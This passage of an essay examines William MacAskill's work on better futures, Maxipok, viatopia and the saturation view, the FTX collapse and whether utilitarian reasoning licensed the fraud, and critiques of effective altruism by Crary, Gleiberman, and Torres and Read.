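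The supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), treats any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. That makes sense for an AI takeover that leaves a few humans alive and nothing else of value. But MacAskill and Assadi count about 10²² star systems within reach, so on the total view, oddly, a blissful civilisation that never left the Solar System would also fall far below that threshold. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse accepts that measuring futures against the best one can make the others sound barren, but he says it would be a mistake to see them that way, because the joy and freedom in them would be real.

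MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds we save from catastrophe may be the ones least worth saving. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average *F* is 10 per cent. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run, so the future saved is worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best.

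The model assumes that *F* is positive. A reader commenting on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* calls it dangerous to assume that survival is always better than the alternative. MacAskill agrees that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority under some values. He gives suffering perhaps four to ten times the weight of happiness, but suspects that missed opportunities for good are a bigger problem because he expects them to be more common.

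### Why a wonderful world might fall short

In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, surrounded by restored nature, and hardly any animal or digital mind suffers. They think this future might achieve only a small fraction of what is possible, even though most of us would call it close to ideal.

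MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to compare the value of different futures. The best future is more than twice as good as this utopia if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than the utopia for certain. Few people would hope for that coin toss, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view isn't intuitive. They add that a gamble can be the better option and still be wrong to take.

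They mainly argue that a future can have a grave flaw that nobody living in it notices. People might own digital minds, or give them votes and soon be outnumbered. They might fill the world with blissful machines that have no friendships or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves. But if only bliss matters, a world full of friendship and achievement could waste most of its resources.

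If a future's value is the product of several factors, one low factor can make it small. Five factors at 0.9 give 0.59, and lowering one of them to 0.1 cuts the result to 0.07. In the essay's toy model, five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, while one in the top 0.1 per cent is worth at least 0.48, about fifteen times the average.

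That result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be better at dividing up space. If all five factors always had the same score, the average would rise to 0.17. Multiplying the factors is also open to question, since someone who adds them up instead would think a world with one flaw was still mostly good.

### Agreement and trade

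A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Hardly any arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether future people will likewise aim for the best future.

People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these help with almost any goal, so the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty and has to decide what to do with it. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

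MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think past moral progress guarantees more of it. Oppressed groups often won their rights by campaigning for them, which chickens can't do and digital minds might be designed never to do. Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but people who start from different values might still reach different conclusions, or not care what the advisers say.

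A commenter on *Against Maxipok* is more optimistic. If people share all their information and want to do whatever is best, theorems about rational agreement suggest their moral views will converge. But the standard theorems assume everyone has the same prior beliefs, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's moral starting points are that similar.

They put more hope in trade. If one group wants Earth to stay wild and another wants as many happy people as possible, the first can have Earth and the second can have the distant stars, and both get nearly everything they want. Trade fails if both groups want as many stars as they can get, for incompatible purposes. It can also encourage threats, because a group might threaten to create something others find horrible unless those others meet its demands. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*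 raises another worry, that a majority might ban the most valuable goods, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs that a hedonist might value highly.

### Why early choices might last

Improving the future's values is pointless if later generations will undo the work. In "Persistent Path-Dependence", MacAskill argues that several events likely to happen soon would have lasting and predictable effects. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways this could happen:

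- *AI could enforce a constitution.* An AI system can check its current goals against stored originals, so the rules need not drift.
- *The first division of space could be permanent.* Enormous distances and protective dust clouds might let whoever holds a star system fend off a much stronger attacker.

Temporary power could also become permanent. A dictator who is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive before those years end. MacAskill and Assadi think value lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

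A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that an AI's values would stay fixed, because it would keep learning and new evidence could change what its concepts mean. An AI told to protect "persons", for example, might revise its idea of what a person is. Engineers could use backups to check that its code is the same, but not to determine how the old words apply to new cases.

### Against maximising the chance of an acceptable future

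If the effects of early choices can last, longtermists have more to do than prevent catastrophes. Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to choose the option with the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following this rule leads to the worse option. In the example, terrorists may soon be able to build a weapon that kills everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as it lasts.

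- Without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- With the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though the world is better off without it. The government would be worth having if the risk were above 5 per cent.

The rule would make sense if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

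One argument is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach the best future. "Better Futures" answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

Another is that there is a limit to how good things can get, and most surviving civilisations will come close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi think there is no limit to how bad things can get, so bad futures would still vary enormously.

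The third is that the best use of resources is so much better than the rest that only futures devoted to it matter. They are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, but most people they have asked would not risk death for endless bliss. Even if the claim is true, different groups may control different parts of space, and if half the stars go to people who use them well, the future is about half as valuable as the best possible one.

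Readers raise several good objections in the comments on *Against Maxipok*. One points out that Bostrom called Maxipok at best a "rule of thumb", so one exception doesn't refute it. A critic would have to show that some other rule usually works better. The same reader suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best future leave less than 10 per cent of its value and so count as existential catastrophes.

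Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill expects the average surviving future to be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best, so if any future worth less than 10 per cent is a catastrophe, much of his work on flourishing is also work on existential risk. But the world government in the example reduces the future's value by only 5 per cent, which nobody would call a catastrophe, so the example still counts against using Maxipok alone.

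### Viatopia, and who gets to steer

MacAskill wants society to reach *viatopia*, a state from which it can guide itself to a near-best future. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. The series introduced viatopia, and he gave it an essay of its own in January 2026. Forethought suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make big decisions after careful thought.

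MacAskill partly answers the objection that "the best future" means nothing without a settled theory of value. He says you can use his model without believing in objective moral truths, because you can measure the future by what you would want after ideal reflection. But he and Moorhouse also argue that people may reach different conclusions after reflection, in which case there is no single *F*. Someone who secures more stars for happy digital minds raises *F* by her own standards but lowers it by the standards of someone who wants the stars left untouched. By contrast, nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.

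Viatopia reduces this conflict but does not remove it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that many of these questions have no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

Steering towards an ideal future could also be dangerous. In the discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse, a questioner, Rafael, compares society to a ship that will probably never reach the ideal island. He would rather improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters. He cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the way to the nearest improvement may lead away from the ideal. Moorhouse concedes that the way to maximise the chance of a great future could be something terrible, such as handing all power to one group and hoping it chooses well. He replies that the series offers a rule of thumb and doesn't claim that the option with the highest expected value is always right. He also hopes that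 both approaches will lead to much the same actions in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under either.

Many of MacAskill's concrete proposals support that hope. He and Assadi suggest treaties that expire unless countries renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and shared control of advanced AI. These mostly delay decisions or spread power. Giving AI systems "good, reflective values", another of his priorities, is harder to defend as neutral, because somebody has to decide which values are good.

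### Is survival easier to influence?

MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* says that America, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to lock in. A single foundation can pay for protective equipment or AI safety research, but rights for digital minds need new laws and perhaps treaties. Some of these questions may also arise only after AI can do most of the thinking about them, which would make early work less useful.

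MacAskill and Trammell reply that survival will attract money anyway. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Nobody has a similar personal interest in the best use of distant galaxies, so MacAskill and Trammell think flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. They also estimate that the problem of flourishing is around 100 times as large in scale.

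If returns diminish in the usual way, those figures make flourishing 1,000 to 10,000 times more promising before considering how hard it is to influence. MacAskill and Trammell say that problems that are tractable at all usually differ in tractability by at most a factor of about 100. By their own figures, flourishing should still be at least ten times more promising, but they conclude only that the two are comparable. Either they think flourishing is unusually hard to influence or they don't fully trust their figures.

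They also admit that the work may take too long to pay off, and that it looks more worthwhile if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. In the discussion thread, one participant asks why MacAskill would rather pause AI development once it reaches human level than now, when a pause would give this work more time. Someone replies that a later pause could be ten times more useful, because AI could help. The participant answers that AI may be worse at philosophy than at science, and better at sounding convincing than at being right.

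### The saturation view

The series leaves open what the best future would contain. On the total view, it might consist of one extremely efficient happy mind, copied as many times as physics allows. MacAskill finds this repellent. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney, he proposes a theory in which variety is good in itself.

Imagine a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it. More well-being makes an area brighter, but by less and less, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. Bad experiences do the same on a second, negative map. The value of a world *w* is the total positive light minus the total negative light:

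V(*w*) = ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*)

- *s* is a point on the map, and μ measures the size of its regions.
- I⁺(*s*) is the total positive well-being at or near *s*, with more distant experiences counting for less. I⁻(*s*) is the same for suffering.
- φ converts these totals into brightness. It starts at 0 and rises ever more slowly towards 1.
- C(*s*) sets how much a fully lit point is worth. Its total over the whole map is finite.

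MacAskill adds the conditions that no single kind of experience can produce all the value that is possible, and that barely good experiences, however numerous, can never produce as much value as better ones can.

His toy version is a three-by-three grid of squares, each worth up to 1, with φ(*x*) = *x* ÷ (*x* + 1). An experience in a corner spreads its well-being equally over four squares: its own, the two beside it and the middle one.

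- One corner experience with a well-being of 4 puts 1 into each of four squares, so the world is worth 4 × ½ = 2.
- An exact copy raises the total in each square to 2 and the world's value to 4 × ⅔, or about 2.7.
- A very different experience in the opposite corner, added instead of the copy, raises the value to about 3.7, because the two overlap only in the middle.

On the total view, either addition would be worth another 4. In this example, copies of one experience can never be worth more than 6, however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9. Barely good experiences light only the middle square, so even a trillion of them are worth less than 1, and less than the single corner experience. This blocks the repugnant conclusion. One step in Huemer's argument replaces a mixture of very good and barely good lives with uniformly poor ones, which destroys the variety that made the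 mixture valuable.

MacAskill says he chose the condition on barely good experiences partly because it gives this result. His independent reason is that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, don't come in barely good forms. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* contrasts his theory with a nearly opposite view of experience, and describes how his map fixes in advance how similar two experiences are and how much each can contribute. Nobody knows how to measure this similarity or contribution, and MacAskill says both may be only mathematical devices for getting plausible answers.

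The saturation view weakens the case for ever larger populations only at enormous scales. MacAskill thinks it might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience to come close to the maximum value. Below that, his theory behaves much like the total view, so extinction would still be a vast loss. It also limits fanaticism, because no outcome can be worth more than the maximum. But it probably doesn't help with the earlier choice between saving a thousand people and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. If a quintillion people are too few to come near the maximum, the gamble still has the higher expected value.

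The saturation view has the most trouble with suffering. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi called a limit on badness "very implausible", but by April the standard version of the view had one. The limit prevents a return to fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of enough extra suffering could outweigh anything else. But it also means that once the world contains enough suffering of one kind, adding more hardly matters. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter points out that it could then be right to send infinitely many blissful people to eternal torment so that one person can eat an M&M, provided that other lives already contain enough of the same kinds of bliss and torment. MacAskill calls how his view handles very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. He replies that any theory with a limit on badness has similar results if it maximises expected value, and that a very distant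 limit would make such cases extremely unusual.

The same commenter thinks the view makes the problems of infinite ethics much worse. If the universe is infinite, other civilisations may already have achieved all the value the view allows, and nothing we do, even preventing our own extinction, could make the world better. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a world. He leans towards using infinitely small numbers, so that an extra happy experience still adds some value, but only enough to break a tie.

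## The collapse of FTX and whether the ideas were to blame

In November 2022, one of effective altruism's biggest donors turned out to have been taking his customers' money. After that, it was no longer a hypothetical question whether a rule against fraud still holds when the future is at stake.

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to earn to give, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. After a few years at a Wall Street trading firm, Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research in 2017 to trade cryptocurrency. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to give away half the profits, and effective altruists supplied most of the early staff and much of the money. In 2019 Bankman-Fried started FTX, an exchange where customers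 deposited money to trade.

FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, began making grants in 2022 and gave away more than $160 million in less than nine months. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. By TIME's count, about $33 million of the money went to organisations connected with MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

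FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried had told customers that their deposits were safe while moving billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026) and has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

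### The warnings of 2018

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other Alameda managers tried to remove Bankman-Fried. In their planning document, which TIME saw, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and said he would lie for his own gain. They offered to buy him out, but he refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 staff.

TIME's sources say that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that Mac Aulay specifically questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty. In an email at the time, a senior figure in the movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, recalled that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. TIME adds that nobody has accused the movement's leaders of a crime, and that nobody who warned them foresaw a fraud on this scale. One former employee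 writes in *some comments on the recent ftx time article* that people who left before FTX existed could not have known at first hand how it treated its customers' money.

MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while lawyers were investigating, but gave his account a year later in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He says former staff had told him that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed badly and always wanted to double down. They expected Alameda to fail, and he believed them. When Alameda and FTX made billions instead, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had grown up. Several of the former staff had come to the same view, and some kept their own savings on FTX. MacAskill says he doesn't remember threatening anyone. He said in a podcast that the person concerned doesn't think he meant to intimidate her, and that he remembers the argument being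 about something else.

His account is believable, though perhaps incomplete, and several of those who left told him it was accurate. But one forum commenter noticed that every complaint on his list is about competence, whereas TIME says he also heard complaints about honesty. The difference matters because Alameda's profits could disprove the predictions of failure without showing that Bankman-Fried told the truth.

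### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had been open about how he thought about risk. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded ten months before the collapse, he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected value. Tyler Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of getting a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears.

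Bankman-Fried's only real condition was that the new Earth be somewhere we could never have settled anyway. When Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble everyone into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that he might equally gamble them into "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 and roughly halves the chance that anything is left.

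| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1 in 29 | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 million | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

Playing another round always raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, replies that our intuitions about such cases are terrible and that anyone who fully accepts the premise faces no real paradox. That answer is consistent if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. It doesn't help in Cowen's open-ended game, where stopping one round later is always better, but never stopping is worth nothing.

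The game has some bearing on charity. Most people are cautious with their own money because a second million would do less for them than the first. A donor's second million can save nearly as many lives as her first, so she has reason to take risks with money she plans to give away that she wouldn't take with her pension. This is sound advice for a small donor with her own money, but worse advice for someone who provides a large share of a movement's funds, because dozens of projects may depend on him. Bankman-Fried's loss was also worse than losing everything he had, because it left other people's accounts $8 billion short.

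### Can the sums justify fraud?

Suppose a trader secretly bets $8 billion of his customers' money. If he wins, he returns their deposits and gives the $8 billion profit to charity. If he loses, the customers lose everything. Suppose also, following the hundredfold multiplier in *Doing Good Better*, that a dollar does 100 times as much good in the charity's hands as in a customer's. Counting in billions of customers' dollars, the bet at 51 per cent is worth:

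0.51 × 800 − 0.49 × 8 = 404

The bet would be worth making even with a 1 per cent chance of winning, since 0.01 × 800 is slightly more than 0.99 × 8. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, he could accept a far smaller chance. The best argument that the ideas license fraud is that when the good at stake is large enough, the harm to the victims barely affects the calculation.

A utilitarian will answer that the calculation leaves out the harm done when people discover the fraud: donors leave, honest charities lose their reputations, and people trust each other less. If losing the bet exposes the fraud, and exposure costs good causes more than about $8.2 billion in donations, the bet at 51 per cent does more harm than good. This reply has force, and FTX suggests the damage can be very great. But it makes the ban on fraud depend on an estimate made by the person who wants the money.

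Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that people would have got their money back in time. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that the judges found he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". A side constraint works in the same way, because it makes taking the money wrong even if the bet is good.

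### What MacAskill had written about rules

MacAskill had warned against this kind of reasoning before the collapse. His 2019 definition paper cited the movement's norm against it, and his work on moral uncertainty gave people reason to respect rules they only half believed in. *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX failed, argues against doing harm for the sake of the long term, both because calculations that seem to justify the harm are almost never right and because doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

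*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019), by contrast, challenges the usual non-consequentialist rules against doing harm. Even a drive to the shops, an example from Greaves, changes who lives and dies centuries later. If the trip will cause 100 distant deaths and prevent 100 others, a consequentialist says these cancel out. Someone who counts the harm she does twice as heavily as the harm she prevents gets −200 + 100 = −100, so she should stay at home and, by the same reasoning, do as little as possible all her life. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term.

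This argument doesn't justify fraud. It doesn't undermine a rule against *deceiving* people, since driving to the shops deceives nobody. But MacAskill was questioning a common basis for side constraints while he and others were telling the public that effective altruists respect them.

MacAskill's language became much firmer after the collapse. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), he said that anyone who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and that if you think you are the exception, "you're duping yourself". The first claim is hard to reconcile with his definition of effective altruism, which contains no rule against fraud. The second, a warning about self-deception, is again a practical reason.

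MacAskill answers more fully in his 2024 reflections, where he says that even a strict utilitarian should be very suspicious of reasoning that departs wildly from common-sense morality. He adds that nobody should be confident in utilitarianism, and that taking other moral views seriously means respecting their prohibitions. He thinks the result is something like consequentialism with side constraints. He also admits that when people confused effective altruism with naive utilitarianism, he used to treat this as their mistake and his reply as an afterthought.

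The appeal to moral uncertainty is more than prudence, because it is a reason not to commit even a fraud that nobody could ever discover. How much protection it gives depends on the stakes. Suppose a woman is evenly split between utilitarianism and a view on which a huge fraud is as bad as letting 10,000 people die, and she can compare the two on one scale.

- If she expects the fraud to save 2,000 lives, it scores 0.5 × 2,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,000, and she should refuse.
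- If she expects it to save a million, it scores 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 495,000, and she should go ahead.

She can avoid this result by giving the prohibition much more weight, or by using one of the methods in *Moral Uncertainty* that keep a theory from outweighing the others just because its numbers are bigger. MacAskill could take either route. So his writing contains a principled limit, but it is weakest when the stakes are largest, and longtermists think the stakes are usually enormous. The practical limit provides most of the restraint, and consequentialists can accept it too. They can follow a strict rule against fraud without working out each case, but they have to admit that breaking the rule would occasionally be right.

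### False, dangerous or badly led

Critics of MacAskill often run three charges together, and the evidence for each is different.

One charge is that utilitarianism is false. FTX is almost no evidence either way, because the fraud did enormous harm and every serious moral theory condemns it. A more useful test is an imaginary fraud that nobody ever discovers and that is certain to save many lives. If you think that fraud would still be wrong, you have a reason to reject utilitarianism, but you had the same reason before FTX existed. The double-or-nothing game is also evidence against strict risk neutrality. MacAskill isn't committed to risk neutrality, since he and Greaves argue that a risk-averse person can also be a longtermist.

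Another charge is that the ideas are dangerous when people believe them, and FTX is some evidence for this. In the discussion under MacAskill's reflections, Ryan Carey says that Bankman-Fried had argued online a decade earlier that stealing wasn't wrong in principle, and that his outlook was an extreme version of effective altruism. Carey adds that effective altruists, about one in a million of the world's people, have committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That comparison rests on a single giant fraud, and any small group that produced one would look just as bad. Carey also mentions several lesser crypto crimes in and around the movement, which support his case a little.

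Bankman-Fried's motive is hard to establish. The appeals court said he used FTX as his "personal piggy bank" for property, political donations and investments, and many fraudsters with no interest in philosophy have believed they would put the money back. Thousands of people have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, and very few of them have stolen from anyone. Still, when a movement tells ambitious young people that the stakes are astronomical, even one who draws the wrong conclusion can do serious harm.

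The movement's leaders also lent Bankman-Fried credibility. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) raises the question of how much "relentless mutual backscratching" between him and the movement's intellectuals helped the fraud. MacAskill had already written that if goodwill towards his ideas had "laundered fraud", he was ashamed.

The best-supported charge is that effective altruism's leaders judged people badly, and MacAskill largely admits it. In 2022, he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" He also publicly praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, though he had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried shared a $30 million penthouse. MacAskill now says there was a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried.

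In his defence, professional investors were fooled as well, and in March 2022 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' money that year at 1.3 per cent. But in November 2021 a forum user called Jonas V had put the risk of customers losing money at 10 per cent a year, though he expected hacking or bad investments, not fraud. He says that he told people and that many were too busy or not interested.

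MacAskill also gives too much weight to Bankman-Fried's old critics having changed their minds about him. As another commenter points out, staying friendly with FTX kept people close to its money. Bankman-Fried's success was also weak evidence that he had changed. If many people play double or nothing with a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, about one in 29 will win five times in a row and end up 32 times richer. The people who left Alameda had told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried liked to double down, so Bankman-Fried might simply have been lucky.

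People could have seen that something was wrong at FTX without detecting the fraud. The company had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and an adviser to its foundation could have asked about this. MacAskill says that knowing it would have helped much more than pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried's character.

MacAskill now advises effective altruists to be stricter than other people about ordinary morality, like a driver who keeps to 30 miles an hour where everyone else does 35. Jonas V replied that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that the people who saw him didn't stop him.

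## Moral philosophy or advocacy: the dispute over the whole project

After FTX, some critics asked whether MacAskill had ever really been doing philosophy. They see him as a campaigner who supplies arguments for a movement and its donors. His defenders answer that anyone can inspect the arguments, and that plenty of good philosophers have campaigned for something. Four kinds of evidence bear on this:

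- *Criticism.* Do experts try to refute the arguments, and do the authors answer them?
- *Changes of mind.* Do good objections change the conclusions, even when that is awkward for the movement?
- *Consistency.* Does MacAskill tell the public what he tells other philosophers?
- *Money.* Who pays for the research, and would they keep paying if it went against them?

This helps a reader who can't check everything decide how far to trust the author, but it doesn't show whether an argument is sound.

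### Crary and the point of view of the universe

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, makes the most ambitious attack. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, goes beyond the complaint that the movement neglects politics and argues that its whole way of thinking about morality is mistaken. In outline:

1. Effective altruists judge actions from what utilitarians call the point of view of the universe. They set aside their own attachments and count well-being equally wherever it occurs.
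2. Nobody can see what matters morally from there. Crary draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked in Oxford during and after the Second World War. On the view she takes from them, values are real features of the world, but only someone with a developed moral sensitivity can recognise them.
3. Acting rightly therefore means responding justly to your circumstances. Sometimes that means helping people, and sometimes it means giving them what you owe them. There is no single scale on which to measure the "most good".
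4. Understanding a society takes the same sensitivity, including an appreciation of what oppressed people suffer. Effective altruists exclude this, so they can't properly assess movements for social change.
5. Better measurements won't help, because the standpoint itself is at fault. Crary concludes that the movement owes its success mainly to how well it fits existing political and economic institutions, and calls it "a straightforward example of moral corruption".

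The case of the dying friend who gave you £10,000 for his nephew illustrates the third step. A consequentialist thinks that keeping your promise has a worse result, because two children die whom the money could have saved. Crary would say that if you were right to keep the promise, the result is not morally worse. This is hard to accept, because you can be sure that you had to give the nephew the money and still think it would have been better if the children had lived.

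Crary's main example is Animal Charity Evaluators. Eight of the nine groups it recommended in 2019 dealt with farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Its staff said they were more confident in estimates of short-term gains than of long-term change. Crary accepts that such reforms reduce suffering and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but she fears they could also help it survive.

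MacAskill's co-author Richard Yetter Chappell has replied at length. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defends only the modest idea that promoting people's welfare should be one of our central projects. He makes three points that bear on Crary's case:

- *Injustice and numbers.* Crary and two co-editors wrote that the movement's metrics can't capture historical injustice. But effective altruists are willing to estimate the value of humanity's entire future, so Chappell sees no reason why they couldn't also make a rough estimate of the harm racism does.
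- *Complicity.* The editors also wrote that the movement supports social structures that cause suffering, and thereby undermines its own aim. Chappell answers that even democracy causes some suffering, and that what matters is whether an alternative would do better.
- *Evidence.* Crary (2024) complains that effective altruists use "evidence" in a narrow, technical sense that relies on randomised trials. Chappell had already argued that any reason for believing something counts, including the historical record of civil rights campaigns.

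These are good answers to complaints about method, but they don't address Crary's second step, the claim that values are invisible from a neutral standpoint. Chappell comes closest to discussing it in his 2023 *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, about a collection of essays that Crary co-edited. He jokes there that a person with a developed sensibility perceives that funders should give Crary's friends more money. He also had to apologise to one contributor, Matthew Halteman, for attributing to him an objection that he had only described.

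A better reply starts from Crary's concession that benevolence is part of morality. A benevolent person who can save either one child or two for the same money only has to compare two ways of doing the same kind of good, so she doesn't need a scale that covers everything. This reply works for most of *Doing Good Better*, but it helps longtermists less, because they want to compare nearly everything.

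Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, also dismisses the puzzles of population ethics as "self-inflicted injuries" caused by this abstract way of thinking. Some of them may be, but a couple deciding whether to wait and have a child without migraines face a real choice that does not come from abstract philosophy.

Her last step is a causal claim, which she supports mostly by showing that the movement and rich people get on well. That may explain where the large donations come from, but not why thousands of people on ordinary salaries have pledged a tenth of their income.

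### One message for the public and another for insiders?

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues in "Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'" (2023) that the movement has always used "doing good" to cover two agendas. The public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while the core of the movement cared about AI and existential risk. Gleiberman claims that most outsiders failed to notice the second agenda, but not that anyone kept it secret.

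The dates partly support her. Nick Beckstead wrote his thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future in 2013, and two years later MacAskill began his popular book with a water pump. But Amia Srinivasan called her 2015 review of that book "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", so an attentive reader could already see where the movement was heading. And donations for bed nets did buy bed nets. The ambiguity mattered more for young people who joined to fight poverty and then found that the movement wanted them to work on something else.

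In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (2023), Émile Torres and the philosopher Rupert Read distinguish moderate longtermism, which treats the long-term future as *a* key priority, from radical longtermism, which treats it as *the* key priority. They say MacAskill is "sympathetic" to the radical version but defends the moderate one in *What We Owe the Future*, apparently "for marketing reasons".

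MacAskill has come close to admitting this. In a 2019 post on the movement's forum, he argued that "longtermism" should name the weaker view, partly because he expected that view to win support and the stronger one to meet resistance. He was clearly thinking about how to make an idea popular, and he pointed out that environmentalists say the environment is important, not that it is always the most important thing.

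Whether the two versions conflict is a separate matter. The far future is one key priority in the book, while in the paper with Greaves it outweighs everything else in our most important decisions. But the gap narrows if you combine the book's figure of 80 trillion future people with the paper's estimate that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹²:

- 10⁻¹² × 80 trillion = 80 lives saved by AI safety
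- 80 ÷ 0.025 = 3,200 times as many as the same $100 saves through bed nets

A reader who accepts the book's population figure and the paper's estimate of what money can do is therefore close to the radical view. MacAskill neither endorses nor contradicts that view in the book. Popular books usually exaggerate the academic work behind them, but this one makes weaker claims. Torres and Read are right that MacAskill defends less in the book than he is inclined to believe, but he didn't hide the stronger argument, which he had published under his own name three years earlier.

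Torres and Read also misdescribe the moderate version. They imagine 100 people, each with a happiness of 100, for a total of 10,000. Doubling everyone's happiness would raise the total to 20,000, while adding 20,000 people with a happiness of 1 would raise it to 30,000. They say MacAskill must prefer the extra people. That follows from the total view, but in the book he ends up with a low positive critical level. If that level is above 1, he would reject the extra people. Torres and Read still have a point, because he would have to accept a similar trade if the extra people's lives were slightly better than the critical level.

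### The publicity campaign and the money

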